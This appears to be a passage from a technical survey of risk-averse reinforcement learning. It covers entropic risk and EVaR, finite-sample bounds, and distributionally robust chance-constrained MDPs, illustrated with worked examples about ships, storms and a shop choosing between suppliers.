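Su and colleagues present both policies as optimal and conclude that a lower α makes the agent more likely to avoid the cliff. But if these figures are right, the policy for α = 60% cannot be optimal. EVaR is never above the mean, so that policy's EVaR is at most −0.074 at any α. The range and mean for the α = 20% policy imply an EVaR of at least 1.29 at α = 60%, which is far better. A less risk-averse agent should accept more risk in exchange for a higher average, but here the average is much lower.

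The identical standard deviations could be a copying error, but the printed policy for α = 60% also looks wrong. Under this policy, the agent moves up in most cells, including the one directly above the goal, so it will often fail to reach the goal within 20,000 steps and miss the reward of 2. That would explain a mean near zero.

One possible cause is incomplete learning. A higher α generally makes a smaller β the best choice for EVaR, and estimates for small β change more slowly if all β values share a step size. The published comparisons with the linear program use α = 30% and 40%, so they do not support Su and colleagues' statement that the conclusion applies to any α.

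### From tables to neural networks

A table is impractical when there are millions of states, or when the state is a camera image. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates q for states missing from the training samples. Su and colleagues expect their update to work with such networks because it is a form of gradient descent, but have not tested this, and Su's dissertation also leaves it to future work.

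The convergence theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because an update to a network also changes its estimates for other states, whereas an update to a table changes only the entries for one state-action pair. With the exponential loss, one large negative residual can also produce a gradient thousands of times larger than usual and disrupt the whole network. Limiting the gradient's size would help stabilize training, but the minimizer of the loss would then no longer be exactly the ERM.

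Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea had already used elicitability to train neural networks for dynamic risk measures in a 2023 paper, which Su cites. These measures are applied at every step, so the objective generally differs from the EVaR of the whole return.

Another approach is to turn the risk-averse problem into an ordinary one. In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues do this for optimized certainty equivalents, a family of measures that includes the ERM and CVaR. Each is the largest value of b + E[u(X − b)] over all numbers b, where u is a utility function. For the ERM, u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, and maximizing over b is the same as minimizing the expected exponential loss.

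Wang and colleagues add information about the past to the MDP's state, so they can use many existing algorithms for average returns, including policy gradient methods, which are common in deep learning. Optimizing CVaR requires this information anyway, but the method of Su and colleagues optimizes the ERM of a total reward without it and so avoids the larger state space.

For problems that never end, Wang and Delage use Q-learning with a recursive risk measure and the long-run average reward. They correct the bias of small samples with multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines estimates from batches of different sizes so that their errors cancel on average. They prove convergence for three classes of risk measures. However, an update may need many next states for the same state and action, which usually requires a simulator. With the exponential loss, an update needs only one next state, so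 the method also works with records of a real process that cannot be returned to an earlier state.

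## How much data a risk-averse learner needs

Since 2025, researchers have proved several finite-sample bounds for the ERM. These bounds give numbers of samples, which the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough in every problem of a given size, and a lower bound is a number below which every method fails in at least one such problem. For the ERM, both bounds grow exponentially with β times the range of possible returns, whereas the growth is only polynomial for the average return.

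Below, ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of a larger error, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

### A loss in one voyage out of a thousand

Suppose a voyage normally costs nothing, but with probability 0.001 a storm causes a loss of 20. The mean return is −0.02. At β = 0.5, however, a storm weighs exp(10) ≈ 22,026 times as much as a safe arrival, so

E[exp(−βX)] = 0.999 + 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 23.0,

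and the ERM is −6.27. Storms account for 96% of this expectation.

An owner who does not know these odds has to estimate them from past voyages. A sample of 1,000 voyages has a 37% chance of containing no storm, in which case the estimated ERM is 0. About 3,000 voyages are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one storm. Estimating the mean to within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability takes about 200 voyages, and estimating the ERM with the same accuracy takes about 1.4 million.

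The second figure comes from the variance. An error of ε in the ERM corresponds to a relative error of about βε in E[exp(−βX)], which requires about

n = (1.96/(βε))² · Var[exp(−βX)] / E[exp(−βX)]²

samples. The ratio of variance to squared mean is 914 here. If returns span a range D, the ratio can be as high as F(D)/4, where

F(D) = exp(βD) + exp(−βD) − 2.

In the worst case, a loss of D occurs with probability 1/(1 + exp(βD)) and contributes exactly half of the expectation. For a loss of 20 at β = 0.5, the loss occurs on one voyage in 22,000, and the learner needs a sample of 8.5 million voyages. At β = 1, it needs 47 billion voyages. The factor F appears in most of the bounds below.

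EVaR has the same problem. The storm lowers the 20% EVaR to −6.48 and the 20% CVaR only to −0.1, but a sample without storms gives 0 for both. CVaR is easier to estimate because it multiplies the weight of an outcome by at most 1/α.

### Discounted rewards and a simulator

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, first released in 2025, study the recursive ERM with discounting. The learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and h = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. (If rewards span a range w instead, β becomes wβ and ε becomes ε/w.)

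The algorithm requests the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and solves the estimated model by value iteration. Let g = γh/(βε). To estimate all values to within ε, it is enough to draw

2SA · g² · (exp(βh) − 1)² · log(2SA/δ)

samples in total. For a policy within ε of the best, it is enough to draw

9SA · g² · (exp(βh) − 1)² · min{ γ²h² · log(4SA/δ), log(4SAM/δ) },

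where M is the number of deterministic stationary policies, at most A^S.

For small ε and δ below 1/4, no method can guarantee accurate values in every problem with

(SA/c₁) · (γ/(βε))² · (exp(βh) − 3) · log(SA/(c₂δ))

samples or fewer, where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants. The lower bound for policies has S in place of SA inside the logarithm. The proof uses a problem much like the storm. Each action leads either to a state that pays 1 forever or to one that pays nothing forever, and the learner has to distinguish two slightly different probabilities.

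These upper bounds grow like exp(2βh) and the lower bounds like exp(βh). In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues closed this exponential gap with a better analysis of the same algorithm. The older proof combines the widest possible spread of exp(−βV) with its lowest possible average. The two cannot occur together, because an average near the minimum means that almost all outcomes are near the minimum too. With the limit F(h)/4 on the variance ratio, the bound for values becomes

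8SA · log(2SA/δ) · (exp(βh) − 1) · max{ 1, 4g² · (1 − exp(−βh)), 2g/3 }.

For small ε, this equals 32SA · g² · F(h) · log(2SA/δ). The bound for policies is SA · (exp(βh) − 1) times the smaller of

- log(4SAM/δ) · max{ 8, 72g² · (1 − exp(−βh)), 8g } and
- log(4SA/δ) · max{ 8, 128γ²h²g² · (1 − exp(−βh)), 32γhg/3 }.

For learning values with small ε, the old bound is exp(βh)/16 times the new one, so the new one is lower only if βh exceeds 2.8. With eight states, two actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls from 146 billion samples to 16 billion. Apart from constants and logarithms, the new bound is still h² times the lower bound, a factor of 100 in this example. For learning policies, the gap between the new bound and the lower bound can be larger by another factor of min{S, γ²h²}.

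Many problems are much easier than the worst case. Mortensen and Talebi tested their algorithm on an eight-state river problem with γ = 0.95, using at most 1,600 samples. For an error of 1 on that problem at β = 1, the new bound gives hundreds of trillions of samples. In the tests, the number of samples needed for a given error rose with β, already sharply between β = 1 and β = 1.25.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) covers a wider family of recursive measures, but Bahrami and colleagues note that its bounds are no better for the ERM.

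*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) studies two methods that learn the same recursive values without estimating a model. It proves that the error after n updates falls in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, but the constants still contain the exponential factor. When the simpler method updates all pairs at once, the theorem uses a step size of a/(n + 1). With rewards of at most 1 in absolute value and γ = 0.9, a must exceed about 16,000 at β = 0.5 and 270 million at β = 1.

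### Learning from existing records

A learner without a simulator may have only a fixed set of records, and these may contain few examples of what the best policy does. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, November 2026) gives bounds for this case.

They measure coverage by comparing two distributions. Let d*(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on a state-action pair, which is its occupancy times 1 − γ. Let d_b(s, a) be the probability that a record shows this pair. The coverage coefficient is

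C = max over (s, a) of min{ d*(s, a), 1/S } / d_b(s, a).

For example, suppose there are ten states, and the best policy spends 30% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the records. The formula caps the 30% at 1/S = 10%, so the ratio for this pair is 10% / 1% = 10. Pairs that the best policy never uses do not matter, so the records need not cover every action.

The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward of each pair. The penalty grows as the number of records falls, and reaches h for a pair with no records. The learner therefore avoids actions that look good only because of a few lucky records. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy is within ε of the best if the number of independent records N is at least

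c₁ · SCh² · F(h) · ℓ²/(d_min · β²ε²) + c₂ · SCh · (exp(βh) − 1) · ℓ²/(d_min · βε).

Here ℓ = log(4SANh/δ), d_min is the smallest share of time the best policy spends in any state, and the proof works with c₁ = 10,240 and c₂ = 640.

The lower bound applies when γ is at least 3/4, there are at least eight states and ε is small. If N is at most

2⁻²⁰ · γ² · SCh · F(h)/(β²ε²),

every method has an error above ε with probability at least 1/8 in some problem.

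The factor 1/d_min is the main weakness of the upper bound. It is infinite if the best policy never enters some state, and risk-averse policies often avoid dangerous states. In the earlier example with two ports, the bound would give no guarantee for a captain whose best policy avoids the second port, no matter how many records there were. The lower bound has no such factor, so a better proof or algorithm may remove it. Bahrami and colleagues describe the upper bound's dependence on S as optimal, but d_min is at most 1/S, so the bound grows at least as fast as S².

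The same paper improves the existing lower bound for simulators, which is useless when βh is below log 3 because its term exp(βh) − 3 is then negative. The paper replaces this term with F(h), which gives a meaningful bound for every β.

### A fixed number of steps without discounting

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study the ERM of the undiscounted return over H steps. The learner cannot query arbitrary states and has to play whole episodes from the start. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step has its own transition probabilities. Let G be the largest return that any episode can produce. In the notation used here, the lower bound on the expected number of episodes is

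(SAH/1650) · F(G) · exp(−2βε)/(exp(βε) − 1)² · log(1/δ),

for suitably small ε and δ. Their algorithm plays the policy that looks best under optimistic estimates and stops once its error is provably small. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best after at most

K² · SAH · F(G)/(exp(βε) − 1)² · log(3SAH/δ)

episodes. The two bounds match in form, but K, a constant times a logarithm, is above 10¹⁴. The upper bound therefore shows how the number of episodes scales, but it is far too large for planning an experiment.

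Essakine and Vernade explain the exponential factor as a mismatch between two distributions. Episodes occur with their true probabilities, but their influence on the ERM depends on those probabilities reweighted by exp(−βX). In the storm example, the storm's true probability is 0.1% and its reweighted probability is 96%. The ratio of the variance of exp(−βX) to its squared mean, 914 in this example, is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions.

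Using G instead of H helps when rewards are rare. In a game of 100 steps with a single reward of 1, F(G) is 1.09 at β = 1, while F(H) is about 10⁴³. The bound does not help in the same way when losses are rare. To express a possible loss of 1 with non-negative rewards, one can add 1 to the reward at every step, but this raises G to 100. Returns still differ by at most 1, and the variance argument suggests that the amount of data needed should depend on this range rather than on G.

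Other results bound regret, the total shortfall over all episodes played during learning. Essakine and Vernade prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a factor of about exp(βG/2)/β. The first such bounds, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), contained a factor of about exp(3βH²).

For other static measures over T steps, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* gives an upper bound that grows like SA · T⁴L²/ε², where L is the steepest slope of the function that defines the measure. For CVaR, L is 1/α. If the bound is applied directly to the ERM with costs between 0 and 1, L is about exp(βT), so L² is about exp(2βT), which again has the doubled exponent. The paper also reports the first bounds for the EVaR, which is the worst-case average over distributions within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence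 of the original one.

### Total rewards with random termination

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a finite-sample bound for the ERM or EVaR of this objective. However, the lower bound of Essakine and Vernade above also applies to total rewards, because any problem with a fixed number of steps becomes a transient MDP if the step number is part of the state. Exponential growth is therefore unavoidable here too.

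The upper bounds do not carry over, because episodes can be arbitrarily long and returns can be arbitrarily low. At γ = 1, the effective horizon h is infinite. For the ship that always waits, with a probability p per day that the port opens,

E[exp(−βX)] = p/(p − p₀), where p₀ = 1 − exp(−0.2β).

At β = 0.5, the threshold p₀ is 0.0952. The ERM is minus infinity if p is at or below p₀, and −6.06 at p = 0.1. Ruling out an infinite value with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 days of observation, and estimating the ERM to within 0.1 takes 5.4 million days. Estimating the mean to the same accuracy takes 14,000 days.

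This example also shows that no bound can depend only on S, A, β, ε and δ. Suppose p exceeds p₀ by a tiny amount η in one port and by 2η in another. Their ERMs differ by about 1.4 at β = 0.5, but telling the ports apart takes a number of days proportional to 1/η², which grows without limit as η shrinks. Knowing the average length of an episode does not help, because both ports open after about 10.5 days on average.

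Random termination makes learning harder even without risk aversion. For average costs, *Reaching Goals is Hard* (2022) proves a lower bound proportional to

min{ L/c, T } · L²SA/ε² · log(1/δ),

where L is the largest expected cost of reaching the goal under the best policy, c is the smallest cost per step and T is a known bound on the time to reach the goal. An ERM bound would also have to include the distance from an infinite value, such as the gap between 1 and the spectral radius.

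Averaging exp(−βX) over observed episodes is a poor way to estimate the ERM here, because the variance is finite only if the ERM is finite at 2β. For the waiting ship, the variance is infinite once β exceeds 0.26, although the ERM is finite up to 0.53. Estimating the transition probabilities and then solving the model avoids this problem.

Another option is to cut episodes off after a fixed number of days and use the fixed-horizon bounds. At β = 0.25, a limit of 84 days loses less than 1% of E[exp(−βX)], but at β = 0.5 the limit has to be about 860 days to keep the loss that small. Costs can then reach 172, and F(172) is about 10³⁷, far more than the 5.4 million days needed for this particular port.

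Another approach uses a discount factor close to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) introduces the two methods that Naskar and colleagues analyse, and relates the recursive objective to the static one. If every stationary policy terminates and no reward is negative, the best exponential values under the two objectives differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K now bounds the expected length of an episode. The condition on rewards excludes costs such as the port fees. The approach also requires a very large sample. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 when K = 10 requires γ = 0.999, and at β = 0.5 the factor exp(βh) is then exp(500).

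## Modelling a reward function that is uncertain

In the problems so far, the rewards were known and the risk came from chance. If chance outcomes average out over many episodes but the rewards are unknown, the risk comes from uncertainty about the average return r·x, where r is the reward vector and x is the occupancy vector determined by the policy.

Ruan and colleagues treat the reward function r as a random vector, with one entry for each state-action pair, and assume that the decision maker knows its distribution only roughly. Their paper came out as a preprint in January 2023 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

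A small example shows how their models work. Every week, a shop orders from supplier A or supplier B. The expected weekly profit is 1 with A and 0.9 with B, and the discount factor is 0.9. There is only one state, so x(A) + x(B) = 1 + 0.9 · (x(A) + x(B)), which gives x(A) + x(B) = 10. A shop that orders from A with probability p has x = (10p, 10(1 − p)) and a mean return of 9 + p.

### A known Gaussian distribution

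The starting point is a model by Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. It looks for the highest level y that the average return reaches with a given confidence:

maximize y over x and y, subject to P[r·x ≥ y] ≥ 1 − α.

A condition that only has to hold with a certain probability is called a chance constraint, so the model is a chance-constrained MDP. For a given x, the best y is VaR_α[r·x], so the model maximizes a value-at-risk. The probability is over reward vectors, not over how an episode turns out.

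Delage and Mannor assume that r is Gaussian with a known mean vector μ and a known covariance matrix Σ. The product r·x is then also Gaussian, with mean μ·x and standard deviation

s(x) = √(xᵀΣx).

Its VaR is μ·x − q · s(x), where q = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At α = 10%, q is 1.28.

Suppose the shop's uncertainty about the weekly profit has a standard deviation of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and the two errors are independent. Always ordering from A has a mean of 10 and a 10% VaR of 6.16. Always ordering from B has a mean of 9 and a VaR of 7.72. The policy with the highest VaR orders from A 17.6% of the time, which gives a mean of 9.18 and a VaR of 7.92. Its VaR is higher than that of either pure policy because the two errors partly cancel.

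A stationary policy is always enough here, although it may have to be randomized. This is because the objective depends only on the occupancy vector x, and history-dependent policies produce no occupancy vectors beyond those of stationary ones, a standard result that Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) recall in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*. Optimizing the VaR of an episode's return, however, can require a policy that depends on past rewards.

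### The worst-case mean

In practice, the distribution of r is estimated from data, and the estimate can be inaccurate when the sample is small. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and the estimate of each has an independent error with standard deviation 0.2. The higher of the two estimates is then 1.11 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the action with the higher estimate tends to select one whose value was overestimated.

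Ruan and colleagues therefore consider all distributions close to a reference distribution, such as the one estimated from the sample. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average of ‖r − r̂‖ over all ways of pairing random reward vectors r and r̂ from the two distributions. The Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution within θ of the reference.

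The mean return in the worst case over this ball has a simple form:

worst-case mean of r·x = μ·x − θ · ‖x‖_*,

where μ is the mean of the reference distribution and ‖x‖_* is the dual norm, the largest value of d·x over all vectors d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1.

Ruan and colleagues prove this with a duality theorem, but a direct argument is shorter. The reward vectors r of any distribution in the ball can be paired with reference vectors r̂ at an average distance of at most θ. By the definition of the dual norm, r̂·x − r·x is at most ‖r̂ − r‖ · ‖x‖_*, so the mean falls by at most θ · ‖x‖_*. Subtracting θd from every reward vector in the reference distribution, where ‖d‖ = 1 and d·x = ‖x‖_*, gives a distribution in the ball whose mean is lower by exactly this amount.

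The worst case is thus a shift of the whole distribution, and the distribution's shape does not matter. Taking the worst single reward vector within a distance θ of μ gives the same answer.

The term θ · ‖x‖_* acts as a regularizer, a penalty that makes the solution less sensitive to errors in the data. What it penalizes depends on the norm:

- With the Euclidean norm, the dual norm is also Euclidean, and the penalty is θ times the square root of the sum of squared entries of x.
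- If the norm is the largest single error, every reward can be wrong by θ at once. The dual norm is then the sum of the entries of x. This is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the penalty never changes which policy is best.
- If the norm is the sum of all errors, the dual norm is the largest entry of x. The shop should then order only from A if θ is below 0.1, and equally from both suppliers if θ is above 0.1.

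Reversing the sign of the penalty gives the best-case mean, which Ruan and colleagues suggest for a decision maker who wants to explore. The resulting problem is generally not convex, so it is harder to solve.

### Why hedging spreads choices

With the Euclidean norm, the shop maximizes

9 + p − 10θ · √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Up to θ = 0.1, the best choice is p = 1. For larger θ, setting the derivative to zero gives p = ½ · (1 + 0.1/√(2θ² − 0.01)).

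| θ | Orders from A | Mean return | Worst-case mean | Worst-case mean, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 77% | 9.77 | 8.56 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 9.69 | 8.18 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 9.57 | 6 | 5 |

Hedging starts at θ = 0.1 because that is the gap between the two mean profits. If the shop always orders from A, the worst case puts the entire error on A's profit and lowers it to 1 − θ. As long as this is at least 0.9, A is at least as good as B. At θ = 0.2, A's profit would fall to 0.8, and the shop would do better by moving some orders to B.

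The worst case lowers each supplier's profit in proportion to the number of orders that supplier receives, so it changes as orders move to B. When 69% of orders go to A, it lowers A's profit by 0.182 and B's by 0.082. Both profits are then 0.818, so the shop has no reason to change the mix further.

Ruan and colleagues assume discounting, but the proof above does not use that assumption, so the same formula applies to total rewards in a transient MDP. If the ship always waits, it waits ten days on average, so an error in the daily fee counts ten times. If it leaves, an error in the price of leaving counts once. Always waiting is the best policy up to θ = 0.05. At θ = 0.06, the best policy waits with probability 65% each day, and the average wait drops to 1.6 days.

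The Euclidean norm has two practical drawbacks. The first is that θ limits the combined error of all rewards. In a problem with 10,000 state-action pairs, an error of 0.1 in every reward has a Euclidean length of 10. A ball large enough to include this case also allows an error of 10 in a single reward.

The norm also treats all rewards as equally uncertain. At θ = 0.2, the shop sends most of its orders to A, although A's profit is three times as uncertain as B's. The Mahalanobis norm, √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) for an error d, accounts for such differences. If the errors are independent, it measures each one in units of its own standard deviation. Its dual norm is s(x), so the worst-case mean becomes μ·x − θ · s(x), which has the same form as the Gaussian VaR, with θ in place of q.

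### From ambiguity to a stricter threshold

For the worst-case VaR, Ruan and colleagues use the Mahalanobis norm and assume that the reference distribution is elliptical. The density of such a distribution depends on r only through (r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ). The family includes the multivariate normal, Student's t and logistic distributions. A weighted sum of elliptical rewards has the same shape as the rewards themselves, so one can write

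r·x = μ·x + s(x) · z,

where z has a symmetric standard distribution with density φ and distribution function Φ. These are no longer necessarily the normal ones.

The task is to find the highest level y such that r·x falls below y with probability at most α under every distribution in the ball. Let y = μ·x − η · s(x). Under the reference distribution, the return is below y with probability 1 − Φ(η). The worst case moves further reward vectors across this line. In the Mahalanobis norm, a vector with z above −η has to move a distance of z + η, so the most damaging use of a limited budget moves the nearest vectors first. To raise the probability to α, it has to move all those with z between −η and −q, where q = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) as before. Because φ is symmetric, the average distance this requires is

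C(η) = ∫ (η − t) · φ(t) dt, with t from q to η.

The level y is safe if C(η) is at least θ. Since C rises with η, a program can find the smallest such η by bisection, which means halving a search interval repeatedly. For a Gaussian,

C(η) = η · (Φ(η) − 1 + α) + φ(η) − φ(q).

The worst-case VaR is then μ·x − η · s(x), which is the ordinary VaR under the reference distribution at the stricter threshold α′ = 1 − Φ(η). The policy x does not appear in C, so all policies share the same η. The problem is therefore a chance-constrained MDP with α′ in place of α.

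The table applies this to the shop with a Gaussian reference and α = 10%. In the last row, the decision maker knows only μ and Σ and allows for every distribution with those values. Nguyen and colleagues show that η is then √((1 − α)/α), which is 3.

| Distributions allowed for | η | Equivalent threshold α′ | Orders from A | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Gaussian | 1.28 | 10% | 17.6% | 7.92 |
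| θ = 0.01 | 1.65 | 5.0% | 15.9% | 7.57 |
| θ = 0.05 | 2.21 | 1.4% | 14.3% | 7.03 |
| θ = 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.30% | 13.5% | 6.51 |
| All with the same μ and Σ | 3 | 0.13% | 13.2% | 6.27 |

Even with a radius of 0.05, the reward vectors that matter for the VaR can move by half a standard deviation each. The radius limits the average shift to a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the worst case can concentrate the whole shift on these vectors, which make up 10% of the total.

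The policy changes much less than the guarantee in this example. Ordering from A 10% of the time minimizes s(x), and the original policy is already close to that.

The equivalence assumes that α is below 0.5. Otherwise η could be negative, which would make the objective reward uncertainty and no longer be concave. Because α′ is never above α, this condition is sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary.

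Having a single η requires the Mahalanobis norm. With the Euclidean norm, the radius in standard deviations would be θ · ‖x‖₂/s(x), which varies between policies. At θ = 0.01, the radius would be 0.033 for always ordering from A and 0.1 for always ordering from B, so α′ would be 2.3% for A and 0.30% for B. *Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* (2025) similarly finds that the effective radius varies between investment portfolios.

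### Risk and ambiguity lead to the same policies

A shop that wants 90% confidence and chooses θ = 0.05 places the same orders as a shop that trusts the Gaussian completely and wants 98.6% confidence. Ruan and colleagues therefore leave out θ in their experiments and tune only the threshold. This equivalence is convenient, but it also means that nobody can tell from the policy alone whether the shop fears bad rewards or distrusts the data.

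Ruan and colleagues describe their result as the first in MDPs to convert ambiguity about a distribution into risk and back, although Nguyen and colleagues had derived adjusted thresholds for other measures of distance in a paper dated two weeks earlier. In the simplest case, the variation distance, a threshold of 10% becomes 5% if up to 5% of the probability may move anywhere. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a radius of about 0.02 has the same effect. Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, extend the Kullback–Leibler case to other elliptical distributions. They also allow several constraints that must hold jointly, which makes the problem nonconvex.

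The Kullback–Leibler divergence also connects uncertain rewards with the EVaR because, by the worst-case interpretation of EVaR, the worst mean of r·x within a divergence of log(1/α) is EVaR_α[r·x]. For Gaussian rewards, this worst mean equals μ·x − √(2 · log(1/α)) · s(x). The VaR, the CVaR, the EVaR and the worst-case VaR of a Gaussian therefore differ only in the number that multiplies s(x). At α = 10%, the multiplier is 1.28 for the VaR, 1.75 for the CVaR and 2.15 for the EVaR. The worst-case VaR reaches the CVaR's 1.75 at a radius of only 0.016.

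Ruan and colleagues prefer Wasserstein balls because balls based on divergences can contain implausibly extreme distributions. If the reference is a Student's t distribution, for example, every Kullback–Leibler ball around it has a worst-case mean of minus infinity. With a Wasserstein ball, the mean can fall by at most θ · ‖x‖_*. A Kullback–Leibler ball also excludes any distribution that gives probability to rewards the reference rules out, so when the reference is a list of past observations, the ball allows only reward vectors that have already occurred.

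Ambiguity also fixes a known defect of VaR, that it can penalize pooling risks. Chen and Xie prove in *Sharing the Value-at-Risk under Distributional Ambiguity* (2019) that the worst-case VaR over a Wasserstein ball never does this. The ordinary VaR of r·x also avoids the defect when the reference distribution is elliptical and α is below 0.5, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations.

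### The return-risk model

A policy that maximizes only the VaR can have a low average return, and one that maximizes the mean can have a poor VaR. Ruan and colleagues combine the two worst cases in their return-risk model:

maximize λ · (worst-case mean of r·x) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case VaR_α of r·x).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. (The paper writes this weight as α and the threshold as ε.) The worst-case mean is taken over a Wasserstein ball defined with the Euclidean norm, and the worst-case VaR is taken over one defined with the Mahalanobis norm and centred on an elliptical reference distribution. With λ = 1, the objective is the worst-case mean alone, and with λ = 0, the model is the chance-constrained MDP with the adjusted threshold.

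Substituting the two formulas gives

maximize μ·x − λθ · ‖x‖₂ − (1 − λ)η · s(x), subject to (E − γP)x = p₀ and x ≥ 0.

This is a second-order cone program, a linear program with additional constraints that keep the Euclidean length of a vector below some limit. To see this, one replaces the two norms in the objective with new variables u and v and adds the constraints

‖x‖₂ ≤ u and ‖Σ^(1/2) x‖₂ ≤ v.

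Standard solvers efficiently find the global optimum of such programs. Beforehand, one calculates η by bisection, so the program contains no probabilities. The optimal x then gives the policy, as in an ordinary MDP.

For the shop with α = 10% and θ = 0.05, the weight has the following effect:

| λ | Orders from A | Mean return | Worst-case mean | Worst-case VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 9.50 | 3.38 |
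| 0.9 | 83% | 9.83 | 9.41 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 9.45 | 9.09 | 6.24 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 9.21 | 8.80 | 6.98 |
| 0 | 14% | 9.14 | 8.71 | 7.03 |

Most of the change happens between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Someone who tried only 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss the intermediate policies, such as the one at 0.8. Compared with always ordering from A, that policy nearly doubles the worst-case VaR and lowers the worst-case mean by 0.41.

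The model uses the same θ for both balls, but θ is an amount of reward in the Euclidean ball and a number of standard deviations in the Mahalanobis ball. If the shop recorded its profits in cents instead of euros, μ·x and s(x) would both grow by a factor of 100 while ‖x‖₂ stayed the same, so the penalty on the mean would become negligible by comparison. A separate radius for each ball solves this problem and leaves the program otherwise unchanged.

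The objective is also somewhat pessimistic, because it adds penalties for two worst cases that usually do not occur together. The mean is lowest when the entire distribution shifts, while the VaR is lowest when less than a tenth of it shifts. There may be no single distribution that produces both worst cases.

Ruan and colleagues choose VaR over CVaR because it is easier to estimate when extreme values are common. They simulate a choice between two actions whose rewards follow a Student's t distribution, where one action is better by a fixed amount. With 1,000 samples per action, estimates of the 10% VaR identify the better action more often than estimates of the 10% CVaR, and the advantage grows as the tails get fatter. This is a good reason to prefer VaR when estimating risk directly from samples. It matters less in the return-risk model, which estimates μ and Σ and derives the VaR from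 them. With a Gaussian reference, the 10% CVaR equals the 4.0% VaR, so switching between the two only changes the threshold.

### What the model assumes

**The transition probabilities are known.** If they are uncertain, a policy no longer determines x, and r·x is no longer linear in what the decision maker chooses. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that maximizing a percentile is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Ruan and colleagues extend their model to uncertain transitions only for deterministic policies, and the resulting program needs integer variables. In 2026, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues set out a general theory for random transition probabilities, including which law-invariant risk measures still allow step-by-step computation.

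**The rewards stay fixed, and the policy does not respond to them.** Nguyen and colleagues state that the random reward vector does not vary over time, and they define a history as past states and actions, without rewards. A shop that sees its profits could order from each supplier for a few weeks and then keep the better one. This would usually beat any fixed mix, but the model excludes such policies. The model suits cases where the true reward stays hidden while the policy is in use, for example because it was inferred from an expert's behaviour, or where someone has to fix the policy in advance.

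**The reference distribution has roughly the right shape.** Ruan and colleagues call the elliptical assumption mild because it applies only to the distribution at the centre of the ball, and the ball also contains distributions of other shapes. But the ball has to be large to include a distribution with a very different shape. If the port's fee is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, its distribution is 0.54 standard deviations away from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. At α = 10%, a ball of that radius has η = 7.1, so the model would use a fee of 0.91 per day, although the fee can never exceed 0.3. *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) criticizes worst-case objectives in general as often too conservative and replaces them with soft constraints on expected returns.

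An alternative is to centre the ball on the observed reward vectors themselves. The formula for the worst-case mean still holds, since it works for any reference. But for the worst-case VaR, Nguyen and colleagues need a program with integer variables, which is much harder to solve for large problems.

The model averages over luck within an episode. If the port's fee is known to be 0.2, then s(x) is zero for constant waiting and the guaranteed return is −2 at every α. The model therefore recommends waiting no matter how risk-averse the owner is, even though a long wait costs more than leaving.

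The same assumption affects the hedge. If a shop orders from A with probability 69%, its expected discounted number of orders from A is 6.9, but the number in one run has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Over many runs with the same profits, or across a chain of many identical shops, the average return approaches r·x, and the guarantee applies to that average. A single shop also bears the risk of its own random choices. It could avoid this risk by ordering on a fixed schedule with the same discounted proportions, which leaves x unchanged.

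## Solving and testing the return-risk model

To use the return-risk model, one estimates the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ from reward samples, chooses the threshold α, the weight λ and the radius θ, and then solves a cone program to get the policy. Ruan and colleagues provide a fast algorithm for large problems and test the model in two experiments, but their tuning procedure explains much of the model's success in those experiments.

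### From reward samples to a policy

1. Estimate μ and Σ from the samples.
2. Choose α, λ and θ.
3. Find η, the number of standard deviations to subtract in the worst-case VaR, by bisection.
4. Solve the cone program for the occupancy vector x.
5. In each state, choose actions in proportion to their entries in x.

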